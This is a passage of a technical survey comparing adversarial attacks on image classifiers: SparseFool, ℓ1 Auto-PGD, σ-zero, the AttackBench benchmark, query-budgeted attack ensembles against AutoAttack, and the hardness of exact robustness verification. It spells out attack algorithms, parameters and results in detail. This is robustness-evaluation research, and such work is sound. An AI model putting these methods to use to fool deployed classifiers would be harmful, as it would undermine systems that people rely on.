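The step with the smallest ℓ1 norm can change more components than necessary. Suppose the margin is 1 − 3u − 2v and u cannot exceed 0.1. SparseFool moves u to 0.1 and then v to 0.35, for an ℓ1 norm of 0.45. Moving v alone to 0.5 would change only one component, but the ℓ1 norm would be 0.5.

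*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that SparseFool changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph and took 7 seconds per image. On MNIST, its perturbations were 2.9 times sparser than those of JSMA, an older attack that picks pixels by their gradients, and 5.5 times sparser than those of the one-pixel attack. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack found sparser perturbations, but SparseFool was far faster.

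A later comparison was much less favourable to SparseFool. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) found that it fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on only 57% of images, and that its median perturbation changed all 3,072 components. SparseFool changes components one at a time, so that median is probably due more to the implementation than to the method. The implementation may have counted rounding differences as changes.

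### Auto-PGD for the ℓ1 norm

The ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD (APGD) is a fixed-budget attack that uses the joint projection after every step and adapts how many components each step changes.

Plain steepest descent in ℓ1 puts the whole step into one component. The box [0, 1] makes this impossible when the budget ε is larger than the distance that component can move before it reaches its bound. The best step then moves the component with the largest absolute gradient to its bound, continues with the next largest, and stops when the budget is used up. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a component can move by one half on average, so the step should change about 2ε components. For ε = 12 and an image of roughly CIFAR-10's size, Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.7 components.

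Steps that sparse would be slow in a run of 100 iterations, so APGD starts with denser ones and thins them out:

1. Start with steps that change a fifth of all components, and with a step size equal to the budget.
2. In each iteration, select the components with the largest absolute gradients, move them all by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, and apply the joint projection. The step size is the sum of these movements.
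3. After every 4% of the run, count the components that the best perturbation so far changes, and divide by 1.5. The following steps change that many components.
4. If this number has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, reset the step size to the budget and continue from the best point. Otherwise divide the step size by 1.5, but never let it fall below a tenth of the budget.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12, the first steps change 614 components by about 0.02 each. If the best perturbation at a check changes 300 components, the next steps change 200.

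The strongest variant also changes the radius. It spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball whose radius is three times the budget, the next 30% at twice the budget, and the rest at the budget itself. Starting with larger balls helps because the best points usually lie on corners and edges of the allowed set, which are hard to find from inside the set but are in the interior of a larger ball. The radius follows a fixed schedule, whereas FMN's depends on whether the current point is misclassified.

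Croce and Hein compared attacks on 1,000 images and twelve CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 iterations each and a budget of 12. APGD left the lowest robust accuracy of any gradient-based attack on eleven of the networks, and on six of those the next best attack left accuracy more than four points higher. The exception was a network with masked gradients, where a gradient-free attack did best. On one ℓ2-trained network, robust accuracy was 27.1% under APGD, 32.3% under SLIDE, 35.2% under Brendel–Bethge and 45.2% under ALMA. SLIDE is an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD that always changes the 1% of components with the largest gradients. Longer runs and restarts removed most of APGD's advantage. On the network Croce and Hein had trained with APGD, ten restarts of Brendel–Bethge left lower accuracy than APGD, 59.9% against 60.3%.

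The joint projection also improved SLIDE and the ℓ1 attack of Maini and colleagues, but only slightly, so most of APGD's lead comes from its adaptive steps. These steps mattered more in adversarial training. A network trained on 10-step SLIDE examples kept resisting SLIDE, but its accuracy under APGD fell to almost zero. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations have similar sparsity, so the network learns to resist only those. Training on 10-step APGD examples produced a network with 59.7% accuracy against a collection of other attacks, nearly eight points above the best earlier network.

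### σ-zero

σ-zero seeks the smallest ℓ0 norm directly. Cinà and colleagues replace the count of changed components by the smooth function

S(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A component of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, one of 0.03 adds 0.47, and one of 0.003 adds 0.009. The slope is steepest at a component size of about 0.018, where it is nearly 300 times the slope at 0.3. Minimising S therefore pushes small components towards zero and changes large ones very little, whereas an ℓ1 penalty would pull all of them down equally.

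The attack minimises max(m(x + δ), 0) + S(δ)/d, where d is the number of components. Cinà and colleagues add 1 to the loss while the classifier is right, but they set the gradient of this term to zero, so it never affects the direction of a step. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute component.
2. Move δ against this gradient with step size η, and clip x + δ to the box.
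3. Set every component of δ smaller than the threshold τ in absolute value to zero.
4. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
5. If the new point is adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η, and store δ if it changes fewer components than the best so far. Otherwise lower τ by 0.01η.

The step size starts at 1 and the threshold at 0.3. The objective is still a sum of two terms, like Carlini and Wagner's, but it has no constant to search for. Past the boundary, only S has a gradient, and step 1 rescales that gradient to full size, however small its weight in the sum.

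For an adversarial perturbation (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the slopes of S at the three components are about 0.003, 0.03 and 1.65. After rescaling, a step of size 0.05 therefore falls almost entirely on the last component. The new perturbation is (0.9, 0.399, 0.05), and the threshold then sets the last component to zero.

Step 3, which Cinà and colleagues call an adaptive projection, gives the same point as projecting onto an ℓ0 ball whose radius is the number of components that survive, so the ball is not chosen in advance. The step is also identical to PDPGD's proximal step for ℓ0 with weight τ²/2. APGD's joint projection, however, is a projection in the strict sense because it finds the nearest point of a fixed convex set. SparseFool also finds a nearest point, on a hyperplane inside the box, but it measures distance in ℓ1 instead of Euclidean length.

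The threshold partly reintroduces the problem with the ℓ0 ball. An unchanged component can move by at most η in one iteration, so once η drops below τ, no new component can enter the perturbation. With τ at 0.3, this happens after about 63% of the run. σ-zero avoids the problem earlier in the run, when a single step can move a component across its whole range. It can also lower τ when the classifier labels the perturbed input correctly.

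### How sparse σ-zero's perturbations are

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on two MNIST, ten CIFAR-10 and six ImageNet networks, using the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. σ-zero ran for 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 queries, with the same settings in every test. The table gives median ℓ0 norms for some of these networks. The Brendel–Bethge attack started from images that the network already misclassified.

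| Network | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge | FMN | PDPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 16 | 19 | 29 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 7 | 7 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon (ℓ∞-trained) | 11 | 16 | 26 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein (ℓ1-trained) | 32 | 34 | 52 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, Jiang (ℓ1-trained) | 20 | 22 | 34 | 66 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 | – |
| ImageNet, Debenedetti (ℓ∞-trained) | 23 | 31 | 58 | – |

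σ-zero succeeded on every image. On the Carmon network, changing at most 24 components was enough for σ-zero on 76.5% of images, for Brendel–Bethge on 66.0% and for FMN on 48.9%. These rates include images that the network got wrong without any attack. The lead over Brendel–Bethge is small on the two ℓ1-trained networks, but σ-zero is much faster. On the ordinary ImageNet network it took 1.2 seconds per image, against 232 for Brendel–Bethge and 0.7 for FMN.

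With only 100 iterations, σ-zero still succeeded on every image, while FMN failed on more than half of them on the Croce and Hein network. But σ-zero's perturbations were no longer the sparsest overall. Brendel–Bethge had the smaller median on five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero on four, and they tied on one. In a short run, σ-zero's advantage over Brendel–Bethge is therefore its speed. On the Croce and Hein network, σ-zero took 0.04 seconds and Brendel–Bethge took 0.40.

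Cinà and colleagues also limited the number of components σ-zero could change and compared it with fixed-budget ℓ0 attacks. On four ImageNet networks with a limit of 100 components, its success rate averaged 9.6 percentage points above the best competitor's. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was best or tied in 14 of 18 comparisons. Three of its four losses were to a sparse variant of PGD on the Jiang network.

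The paper tests the attack on two CIFAR-10 networks with parts of it removed, to see what each part contributes. The full attack's results match those for the two ℓ1-trained networks in the table above, although the paper labels them differently. Success here means changing at most 50 components.

| Version | Success, Croce and Hein | Median ℓ0 | Success, Jiang | Median ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
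| Full attack | 73.0% | 32 | 82.9% | 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 71.7% | 32 | 79.8% | 21 |
| No gradient rescaling | 39.8% | 65 | 52.8% | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no rescaling | 13.2% | 505 | 32.8% | 144 |
| No threshold | 13.0% | 3,070 | 23.8% | 3,068 |

Without a threshold, the attack changes nearly every component, and the only images within the limit are those the network already misclassified. The smooth function alone therefore does not produce sparse perturbations. Adapting the threshold raises the success rate by only one to three points, so Cinà and colleagues overstate its importance when they call every part essential. Adapting it helps much more when the gradient is not rescaled, which suggests that it mainly protects against poorly chosen steps.

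The starting threshold has little effect. On a third CIFAR-10 network, starting values from 0 to 0.5 gave medians between 12 and 14 components across seven values of σ. This is as expected, since τ can move by about 5 over 1,000 iterations, far more than the range of a pixel. The defaults still work poorly on some networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ0 perturbations, σ-zero with its defaults had to change a median of 144 components, while FMN had to change 32. With σ = 1 and a starting threshold of 0.1, σ-zero's median fell to 27.

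### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how an attack distributes it, and ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tested whether these large changes are necessary by capping the change to any one component at c while keeping the ℓ1 budget the same.

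The joint projection handles the cap with the same formula, except that the room rᵢ becomes c or the distance to the edge of the box, whichever is smaller. Shirian and colleagues find λ by bisection and apply the projection after every step of APGD and SLIDE. In FMN, they use it in place of the projection onto the ball at the current radius. They do not change the objectives or update rules, and they run each attack for 100 steps, with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255.

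They then looked for the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. Each entry below gives that cap in units of 1/255, followed by the success rate in percent without and with the cap. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet, and the success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Ordinary network | APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
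|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16: 96.0 → 92.7 | 32: 90.8 → 88.6 | 16: 96.0 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 8: 96.9 → 93.0 | 32: 89.3 → 88.1 | 16: 96.4 → 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8: 97.5 → 93.9 | 32: 93.3 → 91.8 | 8: 96.2 → 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 2: 97.4 → 98.3 | 8: 91.4 → 87.3 | 2: 92.2 → 89.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4: 89.0 → 85.0 | 8: 86.3 → 83.4 | 8: 89.7 → 88.8 |
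| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4: 63.5 → 67.3 | 8: 71.1 → 68.3 | 16: 76.0 → 74.0 |

A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 cases. The median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change shrank by 80%. On ordinary networks, then, ℓ1 attacks make large changes mostly because of the geometry of the ℓ1 ball.

The cap spread the perturbations more widely, even when the uncapped attack was limited to the same ℓ1 norm. Shirian and colleagues reran APGD on the same images without the cap, using the ℓ1 norm of each capped perturbation as the new budget. On ImageNet, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. They also measured effective support, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals the number of changed components when all the changes are the same size. Its median was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

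Attacks succeed far more often when they enforce the cap while running than when they clip the finished perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, clipping afterward left APGD with 46.7% success and FMN with 3.8%, while the joint projection gave about 92% for both. Clipping probably hurts FMN more because its perturbations end just past the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of them restores the correct classification.

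Some of the retention figures overstate how much success the capped attacks retain. A cap can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations, so a perfect attack could never do better with one. Yet APGD's success on the vision transformer rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped run must have missed many adversarial examples, and the 67.3% in the table is only 85% of the best result. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, using five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from 4 points to 2. SLIDE's figures combine the effect of the cap with that of a different projection, because its uncapped runs used its original projection and its capped runs used the joint one.

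When Shirian and colleagues halved the budget, the tightest acceptable cap became looser in 10 of the 18 cases and stayed the same in the other eight. Spare budget evidently lets an attack replace a few large changes with many small ones. A minimum-norm attack has no spare budget, so the smallest ℓ1 perturbations may depend on large changes more than these success rates suggest.

Results varied more across adversarially trained networks. On the Croce and Hein network, APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, though it succeeded on fewer than 9% of images even without a cap. On the network that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms at once, APGD needed a cap of 64/255. On two transformers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, it lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. Such networks have learned to withstand small changes spread across the whole image, so an ℓ1 attack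 has to make a few large changes instead. SLIDE's results fit this explanation less well, since it kept its success with caps of 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 transformer and 4/255 on the ImageNet one.

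## Comparing the attacks at equal cost

Most papers that introduce an attack report that it beats its rivals, but they often rank those rivals differently. They use different networks, settings, numbers of restarts and implementations, and they measure computation in different ways. *AttackBench* removes most of these differences by running every attack under the same query limit. Scionis and colleagues later studied how best to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks.

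### Conflicting results for DDN and FMN

On MNIST networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), two papers rank DDN and FMN in opposite orders, and their medians for DDN differ by nearly a factor of two. Pintor and colleagues found a median ℓ2 distance of 0.79 with DDN and 0.94 with FMN on one such network. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024), the published version of the 2023 preprint *Revisiting DeepFool*, reports 1.46 for DDN and 1.34 for FMN, with FMN failing on about 11% of images.

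The networks may not be the same. Both papers cite *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) as their source, but that work covers several MNIST networks with different training budgets, some trained with plain IBP and others with CROWN-IBP, which computes tighter bounds. Pintor and colleagues call their network the "IBP Large Model", while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call theirs "IBP". Rony and colleagues tested ALMA on the large CROWN-IBP network with a training budget of 0.4. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues probably used this network too, since they thank Rony for providing models and report the same median for ALMA, 1.26, as Rony and colleagues. It is unclear whether Pintor and colleagues used it.

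Different networks are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Rony and colleagues found a DDN median of only 0.97 on what is probably the network used in *SuperDeepFool*. The 1.46 is also doubtful, because the published table lists it as the result of 1,000 DDN iterations, while the preprint listed it as the result of 100.

Tuning accounts for part of the gap. Pintor and colleagues ran DDN ten times on every image, with five starting radii and two run lengths, and kept the shortest perturbation. With one setting for all images, their medians rose to 1.15 for DDN and 1.56 for FMN. That closes about half of the gap between 0.79 and 1.46, but DDN still beats FMN, so tuning doesn't explain why the order reverses.

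The reversal might be due to how each paper treats failed attacks. Pintor and colleagues count each failure as an infinite distance. If Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead took the median over successful attacks only, their comparison would make FMN look better than it was. FMN's median of 1.34 would be the distance at which it fools about 45% of all images, whereas DDN, which succeeded on over 99% of images, would fool nearly 50% at its median of 1.46.

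### Starting points and units of cost

An attack's starting point can determine whether it works at all. Pintor and colleagues started each run of the Brendel–Bethge attack from an image of another class, and its results were among the closest to FMN's. *AttackBench* ran Foolbox's version of the attack with default settings. In ℓ2, it succeeded on only 5.4% of images for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, nearly all of which the network already misclassified. The attack averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it evidently almost never found a misclassified point to start from. Rony and colleagues left the attack out of their ALMA comparison because its official code kept crashing.

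How computation is counted matters most for attacks that need a gradient for every class. In tests by Rony and colleagues, 1,000 iterations of FAB on a ten-class network took 2,001 forward and 10,000 backward passes, or 12,001 in total. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, so they would record this as 2,001 queries. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues would record it as 10,000 because they count only gradients. When Pintor and colleagues gave every attack about 1,000 forward passes, FAB probably also made about 5,000 backward passes. Its total would then be about 6,000 passes, compared with 2,000 for FMN.

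### How AttackBench runs the attacks

*AttackBench* divides the attacks it lists into seven fixed-budget attacks, including PGD and several versions of APGD, and 15 minimum-norm attacks, including DeepFool, FAB, DDN, FMN, ALMA and σ-zero. It does not list SuperDeepFool.

Each attack may use at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. The benchmark enforces this limit without changing the attack's code, by wrapping the network in a query counter. Once the attack has used up its queries for an image, the wrapper returns a correct classification and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't find new adversarial examples. The wrapper also saves the smallest adversarial perturbation that occurs during the run, because some implementations return the last one instead of the smallest.

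A fixed-budget attack has to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. It starts at a preset budget (1 for ℓ2) and halves it after each success or doubles it after each failure. Once it has both succeeded and failed, it switches to binary search between the last two budgets. Suppose the smallest successful ℓ2 budget is 0.1. The attack succeeds at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and fails at 0.0625. The remaining five of the search's ten steps narrow the interval to a width of about 0.002. Each step gets about 200 queries, or 100 iterations.

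Fixed-budget attacks have used much more computation than this in some other comparisons. Rony and colleagues also turned targeted APGD into a minimum-norm attack by searching over the perturbation budget. It reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.38 on CIFAR-10, the same as ALMA, but used about 10,700 queries to ALMA's 2,000.

### The optimality index

For each image, *AttackBench* takes the shortest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. These best distances give a robustness–perturbation curve that no single attack can beat. The index measures how close an attack's own curve comes to it:

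index = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that always fails scores 0, and one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, or 100 on the percentage scale used below. The overall score is the average over all networks.

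Suppose the network classifies three images correctly and two attacks find these distances:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 92.9 |
| Attack B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 85.7 |
| Best of both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 100 |

The largest of the best distances is 1, so ε₀ is 1. The area under a curve is then the average distance, with any distance above 1 counted as 1. The area is 0.567 for attack A, 0.6 for attack B and 0.533 for the best distances. Attack A's index is therefore (1 − 0.567) / (1 − 0.533), or 0.929.

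Attack B has the smaller median, 0.4 against 0.5, but attack A has the higher index because it does much better on the first image. Attack A's poor result on the third image, the hardest, does not put it behind attack B there, because the index treats all distances of ε₀ or more the same.

A single very robust image can push all the scores towards 100, which makes differences on the other images look smaller. If attack B's distance on the third image were 5 and attack A's were 6, ε₀ would be 5 and the scores would be 98.9 and 97.9. The gap between the scores would shrink from seven points to one, even though neither attack's results on the other two images had changed.

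A score of 100 also depends on which attacks are compared. Adding a stronger attack lowers the best distances, which usually lowers the existing scores.

### Which attacks lead

Counting each norm separately, *AttackBench* covers 102 implementations from six libraries and the attacks' original code: six for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. The text speaks of 20 attacks, although the list has 22. All 102 implementations ran on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of them also ran on four ImageNet networks. That makes 650 experiments, not the 815 that the text gives as the total. The three highest-scoring attacks for each norm were:

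| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

VFGA is a fast attack for sparse perturbations, and BIM is an early form of PGD. σ-zero clearly leads in ℓ0, but the top attacks in the other norms are close together. APGD does well even though it splits its queries among ten budgets. The benchmark's developers include creators of σ-zero, DDN, ALMA and FMN. They ran nearly all attacks with default settings, so their own attacks got no extra tuning.

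Attacks that use the same number of queries can differ in running time. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scored 0.7 points more than PDPGD but took about three times as long.

The averages hide large differences between networks, so the next table gives the ℓ2 scores on each of the five CIFAR-10 networks. "Certified" is a network from the same 2019 work as the IBP networks, and "masked" is a defence by Xiao and colleagues that obscures gradients. "Stutz" and "Wang" are networks trained with two adversarial training methods, each labelled by its first author's name. APGD's scores come from its original code, and the others come from AdvLib, a library by Rony and Ben Ayed.

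| ℓ2 attack | Ordinary | Certified | Stutz | Masked | Wang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |

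ALMA has the highest scores in the table on the ordinary and Wang networks, but its average is low because it does badly on the Stutz and masked networks. FAB fails almost completely on the masked network, as it did when Croce and Hein tested it on Xiao and colleagues' defence. On the other four networks FAB averages 94.0, second in the table to DDN's 95.3. It does this with only about 180 iterations, because it uses most of its 2,000 queries to compute a separate gradient for each class. FAB's overall average therefore understates how useful it would be to an evaluator who can rule out gradient masking.

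### Faults in the attack libraries

The same attack often scored very differently in different libraries. On the certified network, FMN scored 85.2 in AdvLib, 74.7 in its original code and 34.8 in Foolbox. The gap between DDN and FMN on that network is only 3.5 points, so the choice of implementation affected the score far more than the choice between these two attacks. Differences like these could also explain part of the conflict over the IBP-trained MNIST networks.

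Some of the gaps come from default settings. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) starts APGD from five random points instead of one. The extra starts use up the queries before the search over perturbation budgets has progressed far, and APGD's ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 falls from 90.9 to about 26. On ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9 in ℓ2 with AdvLib's code and 36.2 with the original code. This may be because AdvLib's default loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, while the original code uses cross-entropy.

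Rounding also affects the results. AdvLib has a second version of DDN that, judging by its label, does not round to 256 brightness levels. The two versions scored 98.0 and 82.4 on the Stutz network, where rounding does the most harm because very small perturbations are enough to cause misclassification.

Other faults stop the attacks from running. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during the projection, and DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on certain class labels. *AttackBench* mentions five programming errors but describes only these three.

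The benchmark's low scores aren't always reliable either. In ℓ2, the Torchattacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It succeeded only on the 5.2% of images that the network already misclassified. Its score should be 0 by the formula, but the table lists 66.2. The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so this problem probably doesn't affect their scores much.

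### AutoAttack as the standard evaluation

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD on the difference-of-logits ratio, targeted FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to fool. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail within the budget.

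The number of queries AutoAttack uses therefore depends on how robust the network is. On the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues used for testing, it averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image at the standard budgets. Judging by their figures, it uses about 9,800 queries on an image that survives all four attacks and about 200 on one that doesn't.

Measuring a whole curve with AutoAttack takes many more queries. Scionis and colleagues used ten budgets: the standard one and nine percentiles of the distances their own attacks had found. If those percentiles are evenly spaced, about half of the images survive at an average budget, and the curve takes roughly 50,000 queries per image. Minimum-norm attacks don't have to be rerun for each budget, and the evaluator can fix the number of queries in advance.

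### A minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

An outer search has to rerun ordinary APGD at every budget. APGDmin combines APGD's steps with FMN's radius rule, so it can adjust the radius within a single run. Its changes to the radius shrink along a cosine curve over the run, and the step size changes in proportion to the radius. If the radius falls from 1 to 0.9, a step size of 0.2 becomes 0.18. At certain checkpoints, the attack also halves the step size and continues from the best adversarial example.

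The ℓ1 version of APGDmin keeps APGD's sparse steps and joint projection. Scionis and colleagues run APGDmin with either the cross-entropy loss or the difference-of-logits ratio loss, and treat the two variants as separate attacks.

### Dividing the queries

In the three-image example, neither attack matches the best distance on all three images, but together they score 100. An ensemble runs several attacks and keeps the shortest perturbation for each image. The evaluator must then decide how many queries to give each attack.

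Scionis and colleagues drew on a pool containing APGDmin, FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and σ-zero, each for the norms it supports. Every attack can also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and all except DDN and ALMA can restart from five random points. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries. The best distances across all runs define a score of 100.

Trying every possible division would take far too long, so they use a greedy procedure:

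1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider every way of raising one run's allowance to a higher multiple of 100.
3. For each increase, calculate how much the ensemble's average index would rise per additional query.
4. Make the increase with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the total is used up or no increase helps.

An attack can restart only if its ordinary run is already in the ensemble. A run towards a less likely class can't get more queries than one towards a more likely class. Scionis and colleagues need to do each run only once, because they record its best distance after every ten queries and can look up what a shorter run would have found.

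They chose the division using 17 networks and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. All 30 are defences for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The average index on the 13 networks was always within 0.4 points of the average on the 17, so the division did not depend much on which networks they used to choose it.

### The ensembles against AutoAttack

The next table gives the average index on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack, first by the whole-curve index and then by robust accuracy at the standard budget.

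| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest in ℓ2, where 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks. At the standard ℓ2 budget, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where robust accuracy was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack.

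In ℓ∞, the ensemble did better over the whole curve, but AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues point out that they chose the ensembles for the whole curve, while AutoAttack aims at one budget. AutoAttack's index may also have been lowered because they reconstructed its curve by joining ten points with straight lines, which overstates the area wherever the true curve bends below them. With ℓ∞ scores so close to 100, even a small error could change which method scores higher.

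For ℓ0, AutoAttack offers nothing to compare with. The 12,000-query ensemble scored between 98.1 and 99.8 on the held-out networks.

The ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries are nested, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later. Extra queries can only lower a network's curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new network without further tests. Scionis and colleagues show such a case in ℓ∞, where stopping early saves 8,000 queries per image.

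However, all the attacks in the pool need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles are unreliable against defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack is partly protected from this problem because it includes Square.

### What the chosen ensembles contain

The 12,000 queries were divided as follows, with restarts and targeted runs included. A dash means the attack was not in the pool for that norm.

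| Norm | σ-zero | APGDmin | PDPGD | PDGD | ALMA | FMN | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 8,500 | – | 3,200 | – | – | 300 | – |
| ℓ1 | – | 9,000 | 2,700 | – | 0 | 300 | – |
| ℓ2 | – | 2,900 | 0 | 6,100 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ∞ | – | 7,500 | 3,500 | – | – | 1,000 | – |

FMN is in three of the four ensembles, although its share of the queries is small in ℓ0 and ℓ1. In ℓ∞ it matters more when queries are scarce, and it gets 800 of the 4,000 queries in the smallest ensemble. In ℓ2, neither FMN nor DDN gets any queries, even though DDN came first in *AttackBench* on both datasets.

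A zero in this table doesn't mean that an attack is weak. Suppose a third attack, C, finds distances of 0.25, 0.47 and 1.0 on the three images. Its index is 91.4, well above attack B's 85.7. If all three attacks use the same number of queries, the greedy procedure picks attack A first, because its index of 92.9 is the highest. Adding attack C would then raise the ensemble's index to 95.0, but adding attack B raises it to 100. Attack C can't raise the index any further, so it gets no queries, although it is better than attack B on its own.

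DDN may be in the same position as attack C, because ALMA and PDGD together may find most of what DDN would. In *AttackBench*, ALMA scored higher than DDN on the ordinary and Wang networks, and PDGD came within 0.3 points of DDN on the Stutz network, where ALMA did badly. DDN's largest lead over PDGD was on the certified network, but none of the 30 defences is of that kind. FMN may overlap with APGDmin, which uses FMN's radius rule.

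The procedure also stops when the queries run out, so an attack that was given no queries might still have brought a small improvement. Because the procedure is greedy, a different ensemble that includes DDN could be just as good.

DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB have no column because Scionis and colleagues did not include them in the pool, so their absence from the ensembles is not evidence against them. FAB's *AttackBench* scores on networks without masked gradients suggest that it could have competed for a place in an ℓ2 ensemble. SuperDeepFool often needs fewer than 100 queries, so even a modest improvement might have given it a high gain per query.

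## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

An attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and so does the best result from a pool of attacks. Exact solvers can measure the gap to the true minimum, but only on small networks. On those networks, the best single attacks found perturbations about 6% to 12% larger than the minimum on average, and a pool of seven attacks found perturbations 2% to 4% larger.

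### Why the exact problem is hard

Most exact methods are for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn an input a into max(0, a). Such networks can encode logical formulas. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". It is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translate each clause into one ReLU. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause above becomes

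y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The outputs of n clauses add up to n only if all of them hold. A method that could always tell whether some input produces a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting them all to 0.5 would satisfy every clause, because three halves add up to more than 1. The proof therefore needs an extra expression that forces each input x close to 0 or 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues print does not do this, since it also accepts 0.5. Their result still stands, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, and the proof can require this to be close to zero.

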